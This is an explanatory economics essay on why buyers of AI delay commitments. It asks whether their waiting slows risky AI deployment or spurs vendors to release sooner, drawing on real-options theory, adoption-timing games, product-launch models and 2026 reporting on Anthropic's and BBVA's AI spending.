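# Strategic waiting by buyers of AI and its effect on the pace of risky deployment

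## What it means for a buyer of AI to wait

Strategic waiting means putting off a commitment because the delay is likely to bring something useful. Buyers of artificial intelligence (AI) do this when they expect a better model next year, a lower price, or proof that a system is safe. Economists have long studied when such delay benefits the buyer, but its effect on the companies that build AI is much less clear. If many buyers wait, those companies may release new systems later and test them for longer, or they may rush the next release to win undecided customers.

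The Spanish bank BBVA adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, in stages. In May 2024 it bought 3,300 licences to explore, as BBVA put it, the tool's potential. A year later, after assessing the effect on productivity, it expanded to 11,000. In December 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a multi-year programme covering all 120,000 of the bank's employees in 25 countries. Another bank in the same position that December could have signed a three-year contract, kept its 11,000 licences and continued learning, or postponed the decision for another year.

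### Committing, piloting and waiting

Here, a vendor is a company that develops AI models and sells access to them. An adopter, or buyer, is an organisation or person that uses a vendor's model but does not develop it. A commitment is a purchase or integration that is hard to reverse, such as BBVA's bank-wide programme. A pilot is a limited trial that the adopter can learn from and easily drop, such as the bank's first 3,300 licences.

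*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models committing, piloting and waiting as three separate actions. A firm that commits pays a sum it cannot recover and starts earning at once. A firm that pilots pays a smaller sum to gain know-how and can still walk away, but it does not earn full operating income. A firm that waits spends nothing and keeps its choice open, which has a value of its own called option value, but it learns nothing about how AI would fit its own work. Tewari works at an investment firm that backs AI companies, and the model's numbers are illustrative, but the three-way split is sound. Most discussion of "adoption" blurs it, and it is also less clear in real cases. BBVA said that after the first year, with 3,300 licences, employees who automated tasks with ChatGPT reported saving an average of 2.8 hours a week, so the pilot was already earning something.

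A buyer can use AI heavily while still putting off a commitment to it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of the year came from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many contracts let the customer cut usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to get firmer commitments by offering lower rates to customers who sign non-cancellable multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

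Contracts are only part of what holds a buyer in place. A few more terms cover the rest:

- Switching cost is what an adopter must spend or lose to change vendor. A bank that moves its customer-service assistant to another model has to rewrite the instructions, repeat the compliance review and retrain staff.
- Lock-in is the state in which switching costs keep an adopter with a vendor it would otherwise leave. The same bank is locked in if a rival's model is better and cheaper but the move would eat up the savings.
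- Multihoming is the use of several vendors' models at the same time, as when a firm sends its programming work to Claude and its document searches to one of Google's Gemini models.

Multihoming complicates the idea of waiting, since a buyer with two vendors can use both every day while committing to neither.

### Developing, releasing and using a model

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing development, release, or use. Development is the vendor's training and improvement of a model, release is the vendor's decision to make it available to outsiders, and use is what adopters then do with it. Buyers who wait reduce use, more or less by definition. They affect release only if the vendor changes its launch plans in response, and they affect development only if their waiting leaves the vendor with less money for it or less reason to pursue it.

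Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing for the research and development of future models. If customers had halved their usage, spending on serving them would have fallen automatically, but development spending would have stayed the same until someone at the company decided to cut it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI systems to build better AI systems. A vendor can do that work internally without an outside buyer on any given day, although somebody has to pay for it.

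Risky deployment means releasing a system before the vendor has adequately tested for its known or suspected dangers and reduced them. A fall in use might not reduce risky deployment, because a vendor can release a badly tested model to a small market as easily as to a large one. Fewer people would then encounter the model's faults, which is a benefit even if testing does not improve.

### What the buyer is waiting for

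A buyer may wait for a more capable model. The next release might do well what the current one does badly, or make a system built around the current one outdated within a year. Tewari found that when an installed system would benefit little from later improvements, faster expected progress can make a firm less willing to commit today, even though it also makes AI worth more to that firm.

Price is another reason to wait. *How banks are looking to tame their growing AI bills* (Place, 2026) describes banks that balked at the cost after technology companies changed how they charge for AI. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports that one consultant's client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, and that the head of one firm called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". A buyer waits on price when it leaves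 a contract unsigned because it expects the price to be lower next year. A firm that switches to another vendor's cheaper model, or trims its usage to save money, is not waiting in this sense.

Some buyers wait for evidence of safety, such as test results, an outside audit or a year without serious incidents. They can also make a conditional commitment, a promise to buy if the system meets stated safety conditions. If enough buyers did so, vendors would gain or lose customers based on how safe their systems are, which is safety competition. But a buyer such as a bank looks first at its own losses, and much of the damage an AI system can do is external harm, meaning harm to people other than the vendor and the adopter. The target of a fraud written with the vendor's model, for example, takes no part in the negotiation, so the buyer's conditions may not protect them.

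A buyer may also wait for settled rules. Community banks rely on outside vendors to keep up with AI, and Ni (2026) reported in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* that bank executives told American Banker that regulatory standards must account for the added risk. The executives were asking for rules, but that does not show that their banks had stopped buying until they got them.

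A buyer's reason for waiting determines what a vendor can do to end the wait. A buyer who wants more capability will sign once a better model is out, so the vendor gains by releasing one sooner. A price cut can win over a buyer who wants to pay less, and it need not involve a new release. Only a buyer who wants evidence of safety rewards the vendor for testing, and even that incentive could reverse if the evidence the buyer trusts is a track record with other customers, because the vendor has to release the model to build one. If the buyer is waiting for rules, the vendor can only lobby for them. A survey that reports "60% of firms are holding off" would therefore be of little use for judging the pressure on vendors unless it also recorded the firms' reasons.

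### Inertia and refusal

Many organisations do nothing about AI because nobody has got round to it, which from outside looks the same as strategic waiting. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would end the delay, since a buyer who is waiting for something can name it. Tewari suggests much the same test for pilots, asking which observable condition would lead to full deployment and which would end the trial. A firm with a dozen trials and no answer to either question may be drifting, and vendors can do little to get a drifting firm to adopt AI, whatever they release.

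It is harder to tell whether a cancelled project counts as waiting. *Banks cancel more AI projects before deployment as scrutiny of returns increases* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports figures from the consultancy Infosys showing that banks dropped 33% more AI projects before deployment in late 2025 than in late 2024. A bank that cancels a project but plans to try again with a better model is waiting, while one that has decided the task does not suit AI has refused, at least for that task. The Infosys figures do not distinguish between the two.

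Permanent refusal may be the weakest form of pressure a buyer can put on vendors. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a mathematical model of users and AI developers who meet repeatedly. In the model, *b* is what a developer earns when a user adopts, *c* is the extra cost of making the product safe, *v* is the penalty for an unsafe product, and *r* is the number of rounds. Against a user who never adopts, a safe developer loses *c* and an unsafe developer loses nothing, so safety is purely an expense. Against a user who adopts, checks, and leaves after a bad experience, a safe developer averages *b* − *c* per round, while an unsafe one earns money only in the first round and averages (*b* − *v*)/*r*. With *b* at 10, *c* at 2, no penalty and ten rounds, the safe developer averages 8 per round and the unsafe one averages 1.

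In one of the model's stable outcomes, nobody adopts AI and developers keep building unsafe systems. This result depends on the assumption that a developer can stay in the market without customers, which no real company could do for long. But it is still true that a vendor has a reason to change only for a buyer it might win. No one in the model delays adoption. Even the conditional user starts by adopting, and so resembles a buyer running a pilot more than one who holds off.

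### The brake and the accelerator

There are two rival accounts of what waiting does to vendors. As causal chains they run:

- The brake: buyers wait → vendors earn less, and an early launch wins few contracts → a vendor gives up little by testing for longer → deployment slows.
- The accelerator: buyers wait → more customers remain for any vendor to win → the prize for the next release grows → vendors ship sooner and test less.

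Contested demand is the set of buyers who have not yet committed and whom any vendor could still win. Pressure to ship is the gain a vendor expects from releasing earlier, with less testing. In the accelerator, contested demand increases pressure to ship. The predicted effect of the brake is to lower that pressure, since buyers who will not sign this year give vendors no reason to launch this year.

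The argument that buyers can slow risky deployment by waiting rests on the premise that AI companies depend on their customers. *Trust in foundation models and GenAI* (2025) claims that progress in the technology depends "almost entirely" on continued user adoption. That looks overstated for the largest vendors, at least over a few years. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in cash at Anthropic and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. The cash alone would pay for more than six years of research computing at that half-year's rate of spending. But Anthropic has also promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and Kahn noted that it owes much of that sum however little its customers use. A long enough drop in demand would therefore hurt the company badly.

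It is less obvious that losing revenue slows a vendor down. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", to meet those commitments. A company with fixed bills and hesitant customers might postpone its next model to save money, or rush it out because it needs the sales. Even good evidence that waiting reduces a vendor's revenue therefore cannot settle whether waiting slows risky deployment.

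Waiting enlarges the prize, and so accelerates deployment, only if uncommitted customers go to whoever has the best recent model. There is some sign that they do. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz called slow for the company and attributed partly to a period when its models compared poorly with those of rivals such as OpenAI. He also mentioned a possible seasonal dip, and one quarter at one company is weak evidence.

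There is some experimental evidence for the last link, from rivalry to less safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between a safe move worth one step and an unsafe move worth one and a half steps, which paid more but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players chose the unsafe move more often when they had fallen behind, and also when their opponent had just chosen it. The effect of the opponent's move was more robust; the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Both findings were exploratory, and the results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. The game is evidence about how rivals treat each other, but it had no buyers, so it leaves open whether waiting customers intensify the rivalry.

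Distinguishing between the two accounts would require evidence of how testing time and launch dates change with demand. If a vendor whose customers were deferring purchases postponed a launch and used the time for testing, while a rival with customers on long contracts kept to its schedule, that would support the view that waiting slows risky deployment. If vendors launched earlier or cut safety testing when a large block of buyers was about to choose, that would support the view that waiting speeds it up. Launch dates alone are weak evidence, because a shortage of computing power can also delay a launch, and a model may simply be ready sooner.

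Public reports rarely come near that standard. In September 2026, as both companies prepared to list their shares, OpenAI warned that safeguards on its Astra model might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Pressure from waiting buyers may have led Anthropic to intervene less, but a more accurate filter could equally explain the drop. OpenAI was selling to many of the same customers, yet it warned of interruptions rather than advertising fewer.

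Direct tests of the whole chain are scarce. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, reviewed models of AI development and found that they neglect the social setting, including users. They leave for future research the question of when users' trust and adoption decisions "slow down or accelerate risky AI races". Han also co-wrote the race experiment and the model of trust, so even the work closest to this question comes largely from one circle of researchers. Research on buyers, in turn, neglects their effect on development. Tewari's model assumes that buyers' decisions cannot change how fast the technology improves, so it cannot show whether waiting acts as a brake or an accelerator.

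## Theory of adoption timing: when waiting pays the buyer

A buyer who delays a purchase gives up whatever the system would have earned in the meantime, so waiting is worthwhile only if it brings a larger benefit. Economists treat this as an options problem. A firm that could install an AI system but hasn't yet has the right, but not the obligation, to buy it. Buying uses up that right, so the firm should buy only when the system is worth at least its cost plus the value of being able to decide later.

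*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates this with an imaginary factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. After costs, at a discount rate of 10%, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

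The $86 difference is the sum of a loss and two gains. The firm that waits loses the first widget, worth $100. It gains about $73 by paying the $800 a year later, and about $114 by not building if the price falls, when a firm that had already built would own a factory worth $550 that had cost $800. The chance of a high price adds nothing to the case for waiting, because a firm that built at once would benefit from it too. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost widget would outweigh the two gains combined, and the firm should build immediately.

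### The standard result

The widget price settles after a year, but the value of most projects keeps changing. McDonald and Siegel solved this harder case in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a 1982 working paper published in a journal in 1986, and Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) made the method standard. The project's value, *V*, grows at an average rate *μ* and fluctuates with volatility *σ*, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. At any time the firm can pay a nonrefundable cost *I* to receive the project. It discounts the future at a rate *r*, which must exceed *μ* or the firm would wait forever.

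The firm's best plan is to pick a threshold, *V*\*, and commit the first time *V* reaches it. Committing then yields *V*\* − *I*, but at an unknown date, so the firm needs to know what a dollar on that date is worth today. Take *V* raised to some power *β*. On average, *V*^*β* grows at the rate ½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + *μβ*. Choose the positive *β* that makes this growth rate equal to *r*:

½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + *μβ* − *r* = 0

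Growth and discounting now cancel exactly, so a payment of *V*\*^*β* on the day of commitment is worth *V*^*β* today, and a dollar on that day is worth (*V*/*V*\*)^*β*. The whole plan is worth

(*V*\* − *I*) × (*V*/*V*\*)^*β*

A higher threshold makes the first factor larger, but the firm takes longer to reach it, which makes the second factor smaller. The product is greatest at

*V*\* = *β*/(*β* − 1) × *I*

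With *r* at 10% and *μ* at 2.5%, volatility of 10% gives a *β* of 2.9 and a multiple of about 1.5. Volatility of 30% gives a *β* of 1.7 and a multiple of about 2.4. A bank planning to sink $1 million into an AI system should therefore wait until the system is worth roughly $1.5 million at the lower volatility and $2.4 million at the higher. McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb was a multiple of two, which holds when the project's value has no upward trend and its variance (*σ*²) equals the interest rate.

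They also wrote that the ordinary rule, to invest whenever benefits exceed costs, is right when the variance is zero, but this is true only if the value is not growing. At 2.5% growth and no volatility, the multiple is still 1.33, because a firm that knows the project will be worth more later can gain by postponing the cost. So a buyer can have a reason to wait even if it is not unsure about AI.

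Two features of real purchases shrink the multiple. First, the opportunity may disappear, for instance because a rival wins the customers the system would have served. McDonald and Siegel showed that a constant yearly chance of this adds to the discount rate. At 30% volatility, a 10% chance lowers the multiple from 2.4 to about 1.7.

Second, the multiple applies only to money the buyer cannot recover. A customer on a pay-as-you-go contract, like many of Anthropic's, sinks only the cost of integration, compliance work and training. Under option theory, such a customer has much less reason to delay than a firm considering a non-cancellable three-year deal. Vendors can therefore get hesitant buyers started by selling without a commitment.

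### Why faster progress can delay commitment

Faster progress delays commitment when a firm that buys today will miss part of the later gains. In the formula, raising *μ* from 2.5% to 5% at 30% volatility lifts the multiple from 2.4 to 3.3, but a project whose income grows faster is also worth more from the start. If the income keeps growing at *μ* after installation, the firm should wait until a project costing $1 million would earn about $178,000 a year when growth is 2.5%, but only about $165,000 when growth is 5%. Faster growth slightly hastens commitment in this case because a firm that has already installed the system gets all of that growth.

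The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in a 1976 essay, reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), that firms' expectations about future innovation strongly affect whether they adopt what is already on sale. He argued that these expectations often explain behaviour that would look irrational if technology stood still. Paul David's *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* explains the mechanism. When suppliers innovate faster, their customers expect larger losses through obsolescence, so the promise of faster innovation can delay adoption. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) provides some evidence for Rosenberg's argument from outside AI. It found that makers of printed circuit boards were less inclined to adopt a new assembly method when they were uncertain how it would improve.

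Tewari's model of AI adoption accounts for the missed progress with a number, *ρ*, between 0 and 1. It is the share of future improvement that an installed system captures without the firm paying for installation again. *ρ* is high when the firm can replace the underlying AI model as a separate part, and low when the system's instructions, data links and controls all depend on the quirks of a single model.

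The model has two dates. The frontier, meaning how good and how cheap the best available AI is, stands at 1 today and will be higher at the second date, by an uncertain amount. A firm's surplus in each period is its own skill with AI multiplied by the frontier available to it. Tewari's example firm starts with a skill of 0.8 and has these choices:

- **Deploy:** pay 2, earn 0.8 at once, and raise its skill to 1.0 by running the system.
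- **Pilot:** pay 0.12, earn nothing yet, and raise its skill to 1.2. It decides about deployment at the second date, once it has seen the new frontier.
- **Wait:** pay nothing, learn nothing, and decide at the second date with a skill of 0.8.

Suppose the firm expects the frontier to reach 1.8, and *ρ* is 0.2. A deployed system would then capture a fifth of the 0.8 improvement and operate at 1.16. With income at the second date discounted by 5%, deployment is worth 0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.16, or −0.098. Raise *ρ* to 0.8 and the system operates at 1.64, which makes deployment worth 0.358. The pilot and the wait do not depend on *ρ*, since the firm has not yet installed anything. Their values are 0.117 and 0.014. Tewari gives these results for different expected frontiers:

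| Expected frontier | *ρ* | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

In the two rows with *ρ* at 0.2, deployment goes from a small loss to a small profit when the expected frontier rises from 1.8 to 2.4, so a firm that considered only whether AI is profitable would now go ahead. But the pilot gains over five times as much as deployment, and even waiting gains slightly more than deployment. To justify immediate deployment, the system has to capture about 48% of future progress when the expected frontier is 1.8 and about 73% when it is 2.4.

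Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox, and it has limits. A small further improvement in the expected frontier favours waiting over deployment only if

*k* × Pr(later deployment pays) > *ρ* × (*k* + *d*)

where *k* is the firm's present skill and *d* is what it learns by deploying. For the example firm with *ρ* at 0.2, the chance that later deployment pays has to exceed 25%. That chance is only about 5% when the expected frontier is 1.8, and about 35% when it is 2.4. With *ρ* at 0.8 no probability is high enough, and faster progress never makes pure waiting more attractive relative to deployment. So the paradox needs a system that ages badly and a firm that is fairly likely to buy later.

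If the range of possible frontiers widens while the average stays the same, piloting and waiting become more valuable, because the firm can decline to deploy after a disappointing year. The value of deploying does not change, because a firm that deploys in Tewari's model keeps the system running in both good and bad years. A real firm could switch off a disappointing system and stop paying the fees, so the model probably somewhat understates the value of deploying.

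The case for piloting also depends on the example's questionable assumption that a pilot adds 0.4 to the firm's skill while full deployment adds only 0.2. Tewari acknowledges that full deployment may teach more, because it exposes the firm to real working conditions. If the pilot also added 0.2, its value at an expected frontier of 1.8 would be about −0.045, and with *ρ* at 0.2 the firm would do best to wait. "Pilot early, commit late" is therefore good advice only if the pilot teaches the firm an unusual amount for its price.

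Tewari uses illustrative figures and accounts for strategic competition only as a fixed cost of delay. At 1.8 with *ρ* at 0.2, immediate deployment would be the best choice if that cost were above 0.215, about a tenth of the price of deployment. The size of that cost depends on what other buyers do.

### Letting others go first

A buyer who is unsure whether AI will work can learn from those who have already tried it. For example, BBVA published an estimate of how much time ChatGPT saved its staff, which every other bank could read for free. But some buyer has to adopt first, even if every buyer hopes to learn from the others.

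In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) analysed a game in which each player's investment reveals some of what that player knows, so every player has a reason to wait and watch the others. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the model include a simple case in which the state of the world is either good or bad. The example below illustrates this case with two firms and invented numbers.

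A technology is equally likely to be good or bad. Each firm spots a promising use for it 70% of the time if it is good and 30% of the time if it is bad, so a firm that has spotted one believes the technology has a 70% chance of being good. Adoption costs 0.6 and returns 1 if the technology is good and nothing if it is bad. Adopting at once is therefore worth 0.1 on average to a firm that has spotted a use.

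Now suppose the other firm is sure to adopt immediately if it has spotted a use. Seeing it adopt would raise the probability that the technology is good to 84%. Seeing it do nothing would lower the probability to 50%, and the watching firm would stay out. Even with a 10% discount for the delay, watching first is worth about 0.13, compared with 0.1 for adopting immediately. But the other firm can make the same calculation, and if both wait, neither learns whether the other has spotted a use.

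In equilibrium, each firm that has spotted a use adopts at once with a probability of 78%, which makes waiting to see what the other does worth exactly as much as adopting. Each firm's expected gain is then 0.1, the same as if it could not see the other, so delay cancels the entire benefit of learning. If neither firm adopts at once, each takes the other's inaction as bad news and lowers its estimate of the probability that the technology is good to 58%. This is just under the 60% that would justify the cost, so neither ever adopts. That can happen even when the technology is good and both firms have found a use for it.

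Chamley and Gale found that beyond a certain point, adding players increases the number who delay but does not speed up investment or the flow of information. With very many players, there is a period of low investment followed by either a surge or a collapse. If players can respond to each other almost instantly, the game ends quickly and herding may make investment collapse, while longer gaps between decisions remove the herding. If AI buyers behaved like this, the number of firms waiting would be a poor guide to how long they would wait, because a modest piece of news could move many of them at once.

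In that model a firm learns only that others have invested. Reports of how a system performed can reveal more, which gives firms a stronger reason to let someone else try it first. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys models of this kind. In one, by Mariotti, the first adoption shows everyone the technology's true quality, but nobody may ever adopt, because each firm would rather learn from another's adoption. In another, by Kapur, each adoption gives only partial information about quality, so the remaining firms start a new round of waiting after each one.

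Tewari's model helps to show a limit to free-riding. A bank can learn from BBVA that ChatGPT saves employees time, but it needs its own pilot or deployment to learn which of its records are fit to use and which of its procedures would break. Buyers therefore gain most from watching others when their doubts are about the technology itself, including whether it is safe, and least when their doubts are about their own organisation.

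### Waiting for others to join

Some technologies are worth more to each user when others use compatible ones, which gives a buyer another reason not to move first. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether this could keep an industry on an inferior standard. It cannot if the firms have identical preferences and full information. The last firm to choose will join the others on the better standard, so the firm before it can switch safely, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm. If firms are unsure of each other's preferences, each may mildly favour the switch but still wait for another to begin, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia.

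When an industry can only switch gradually, early adopters also bear more than their share of the burden, because for a time they are incompatible with almost everyone. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, found that this too can produce excess inertia. Gradual switching can also produce the opposite, because those deciding whether to switch may ignore the users they leave stranded on the old standard.

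Competition between standards can delay adoption even among buyers who want the product. *Adoption Delay in a Standards War* (Rysman, 2003) models a market in which firms split between two technologies and consumers put off choosing. With a single standard, consumers in the model adopt immediately. Rysman matched this pattern to the history of 56K modems, which connected home computers to the internet over telephone lines.

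This reasoning applies only loosely to most AI purchases so far. A law firm that uses a model to summarise documents gains little when other law firms choose the same model. Other buyers' choices would matter more if different companies' AI systems had to interact directly, or if outside developers wrote tools only for the most popular model. A buyer might then wait to see which vendor won, even if the current products were good.

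### Getting in before a rival

Competition gives firms a reason to adopt AI early rather than wait, if the first firm in an industry to use it can take its rivals' customers. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, studied two rivals deciding when to adopt a cost-saving technology. Adopting early brings extra profit at the rival's expense, but the technology gets cheaper to install over time.

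Suppose two firms each earn 1 a year without the technology. If only one has it, that firm earns 2.2 and the other 0.6. If both have it, each earns 1.2. Installation costs 10 today, that cost falls continuously at 20% a year, and the discount rate is 10%. Reinganum assumed that firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. With these numbers, one firm would then adopt after about four and a half years and the other after about eight, and the earlier adopter would do better.

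Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, dropped the assumption that firms can commit to an adoption date in advance. The firm due to go second would now rather adopt just before its rival, so the rival moves earlier still, until going first is no better than going second. In the example, the first adoption happens after about ten weeks, and each firm's profits have a present value of 7.9, compared with 10 if nobody had invented the technology.

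Pre-emption requires a large enough gain from being the sole adopter. If the sole adopter earned 1.9 a year instead of 2.2, there would be another stable outcome in which both firms waited more than thirteen years, because neither could gain by adopting sooner. Competition to adopt first eliminates the advantage of doing so when there are two firms, but not always when there are more.

Mason and Weeds (2003) found that pre-emption, the race to invest first, reduces the option value of waiting described earlier and may eliminate it. When each firm's payoff also depends on whether others invest, that dependence and pre-emption together can make firms invest sooner than they otherwise would. How much of this applies to AI depends on how long a lead lasts. Vendors sell the same models to all the firms in an industry, so a bank that installs one this year may be ahead only until its competitors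 do the same. David noted that firms have less reason to bear the cost of adopting early when they expect everyone else to follow soon.

Whether buyers race to adopt or wait can depend on how confident they are. Hoppe describes her own model, in which two rivals are unsure whether a technology works and the first to adopt reveals the answer to both. They race if the probability of success is above a critical level, and below it each would rather adopt second. A small loss of confidence around that level can therefore turn a race into a waiting game, which can leave both firms better off because they no longer lose profit by adopting too early. In principle, one well-publicised AI failure could shift an industry from racing to waiting, and one convincing success could do the reverse.

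### The vendor's part in the buyer's delay

A vendor that releases a much better model every few months gives its customers a reason to delay buying. Merely announcing a better model may be enough. Hoppe's survey includes a theoretical model by Balcer and Lippman in which news of a discovery leads firms to put off adopting the current version. Vendors may therefore cause some of this waiting through their own release schedules.

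A vendor can reduce this kind of delay by making sure customers who buy now will benefit from later models, which raises *ρ* in Tewari's terms. It could upgrade the model inside an existing product at no extra charge, which would keep the customer tied to that vendor. But *ρ* also rises when the buyer designs its system to work with any vendor's model. That buyer can deploy AI today without committing to a vendor, and remains part of the contested demand.

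Like Tewari's model, the other models of buyers take the arrival of better technology as given. They don't establish whether a vendor whose customers were waiting would slow its releases, so that each AI model stayed current for longer, or release the next one sooner.

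## Theory of release timing: how waiting buyers change a vendor's launch date

A company with no rivals can lose money by launching too often, because customers come to expect a better version soon and some wait for it. *Optimizing Product Launches in the Presence of Strategic Consumers* (Lobel, Patel, Vulcano and Zhang, 2016) models this problem for a firm whose technology keeps improving. At any moment, the firm can pay a fixed cost to launch a version with all the progress so far. Customers look ahead and buy a version only if that leaves them better off than skipping it.

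The sooner a firm plans to launch its next version, the less it can charge for the current one, because customers can skip a version. Suppose each year of progress makes a year's use of the product worth $100 more, and the firm launches a version one year after the last. A customer who skips this version can buy the next one, which will include the same improvement, so the customer will pay only for having the improvement until then. That is worth about $100 if the next launch is a year away and about $200 if it is two years away.

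Lobel and colleagues found that a firm that does not announce its plans launches in regular steps of equal improvement. If the firm can commit to a schedule, its best schedule usually alternates between minor and major launches. The profit gain from committing was between 4% and 12%. A schedule helps because customers pay more for a small update when they know that nothing will replace it for a long time. Without a schedule, they have little reason to believe this, because the firm would like to launch again as soon as they have paid.

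A stripped-down version of the problem, with steady progress, regular launches and no launch cost, shows what happens as customers grow more patient. Let *g* be the yearly improvement, *T* the interval between launches, and *r* the discount rate of both the firm and its customers. Each version sells for *g* × *T* × (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*, and all future launches together are worth

*g* × *T* × e^(−*rT*)/*r*

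today. This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. A discount rate of 50% a year gives a launch every two years, and a rate of 25% gives one every four. If the firm's rate stays at 50% and only the customers become more patient, the best interval still grows, from two years to about 3.2 as their rate falls towards zero. Impatient customers pay almost the same whatever is coming next, so the firm can launch often. Patient customers care about the later years too, and the firm earns more by leaving each version unreplaced for longer.

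*Multigeneration Product Diffusion in the Presence of Strategic Consumers* also models successive product generations and gives a similar result on timing. A larger improvement in performance generally favours introducing the new generation later. The firm can even benefit from patient customers if the improvement is fairly small.

This is the clearest theoretical case of waiting buyers slowing releases, but it fits AI imperfectly. Customers in Lobel and colleagues' model pay once and keep the product. Pay-as-you-go customers have little reason to wait, so a vendor loses little revenue by releasing a successor quickly. The argument applies better to fixed multi-year deals. The model also leaves out testing, because its products have no faults and the firm delays to protect its price. Finally, less frequent launches are larger. A version launched after four years contains twice as much new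 technology as one launched after two, so a vendor that spent the extra time only on adding capability could release more untested capability at once.

### Releasing early and patching later

A software vendor can keep testing before launch, or it can release a product with bugs and patch them afterwards. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled this choice and found that a larger market favours an earlier, buggier release, because the vendor pays to write a patch once and can then copy it to any number of users for almost nothing.

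Suppose, for example, that releasing a month early earns a vendor $20 per customer, that the extra bugs cost it $5 per customer in refunds and lost goodwill, and that the extra patches cost $3 million to write. With 100,000 customers, early release brings in $2 million and costs $3.5 million, so the vendor should keep testing. With a million customers, it brings in $20 million and costs $8 million. The break-even point is 200,000 customers. A carmaker gets no such advantage from size because it has to repair every car. Arora and colleagues found that market size does not affect the quality of physical goods.

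When buyers wait, fewer customers would use the product during that extra month. If 500,000 of 1 million customers will not sign until next year whatever the vendor does, early release brings in $10 million instead of $20 million, while the patches still cost $3 million. Waiting by buyers therefore favours more testing in this model, but not by enough to change the decision in this example.

Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, because customers also gain from having it sooner. That conclusion would be harder to defend if the software's faults hurt people who never bought it.

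Competition brings the release forward. In a 2003 draft of *Sell First, Fix Later*, the same economists added a second firm to their model and found that the firm whose product customers value more always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get to use it sooner and the firm invests more in patching. Competition also seems to affect how long vendors take to patch software flaws. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found this effect in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* by comparing flaws shared by different numbers of vendors.

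Most AI customers use a model over the internet while the vendor runs it, an arrangement known as software as a service. *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) compares a vendor of this kind with one whose customers run the software themselves. In its model, the vendor that runs its own software bears more of the cost of defects, but it still does best by releasing earlier than the other vendor, with more defects, and patching a smaller share of them. It also makes a larger profit. This is some reason to doubt that shifting costs onto AI vendors would be enough to delay their launches. But the two kinds of vendor differ in more than who pays for defects, so the result does not isolate the effect of liability.

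### Users as testers

A vendor also learns about a product's bugs from its users after release. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, cite 2.5 million crash reports a day at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Their model treats such reports as a substitute for testing. Before release, the firm's own testers find the remaining bugs at a fixed rate. After release, the testers stop, and the rate of discovery depends on the number of users, the share who send reports, and how much each of them finds.

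If most buyers are waiting, an early release reaches few users and turns up few bugs, which makes in-house testing more worthwhile. But the model also includes a goodwill cost that rises with both the number of bugs and the number of users exposed to them, so a fault the firm discovers while it has few users does less damage to its reputation. A vendor could therefore decide to release early in a cautious market, even with more bugs.

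August and Niculescu found cases in which the firm should delay release when customers report more errors. One reason is that a bug found by a customer costs more to process than one found in-house, because users' reports vary in quality and staff may have to reproduce the error before they can fix it.

Buyers can also force a delay by refusing a product that is too faulty. In the model, nobody adopts until

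*a* ≥ *c* × *B*/*Y*

where *a* is the product's basic appeal, *B*/*Y* is the number of bugs for each unit of code, and *c* measures how much bugs put buyers off. August and Niculescu's numerical examples set *a* at 4, and a firm with the least disciplined development process starts with a bug density of 2. With *c* at 0.4, that firm could find buyers immediately. With *c* at 3 it would first have to fix a third of its bugs, and with *c* at 6, two thirds. Buyers who wait for safety would act on a vendor in much this way, by raising *c* until an early launch wins nobody.

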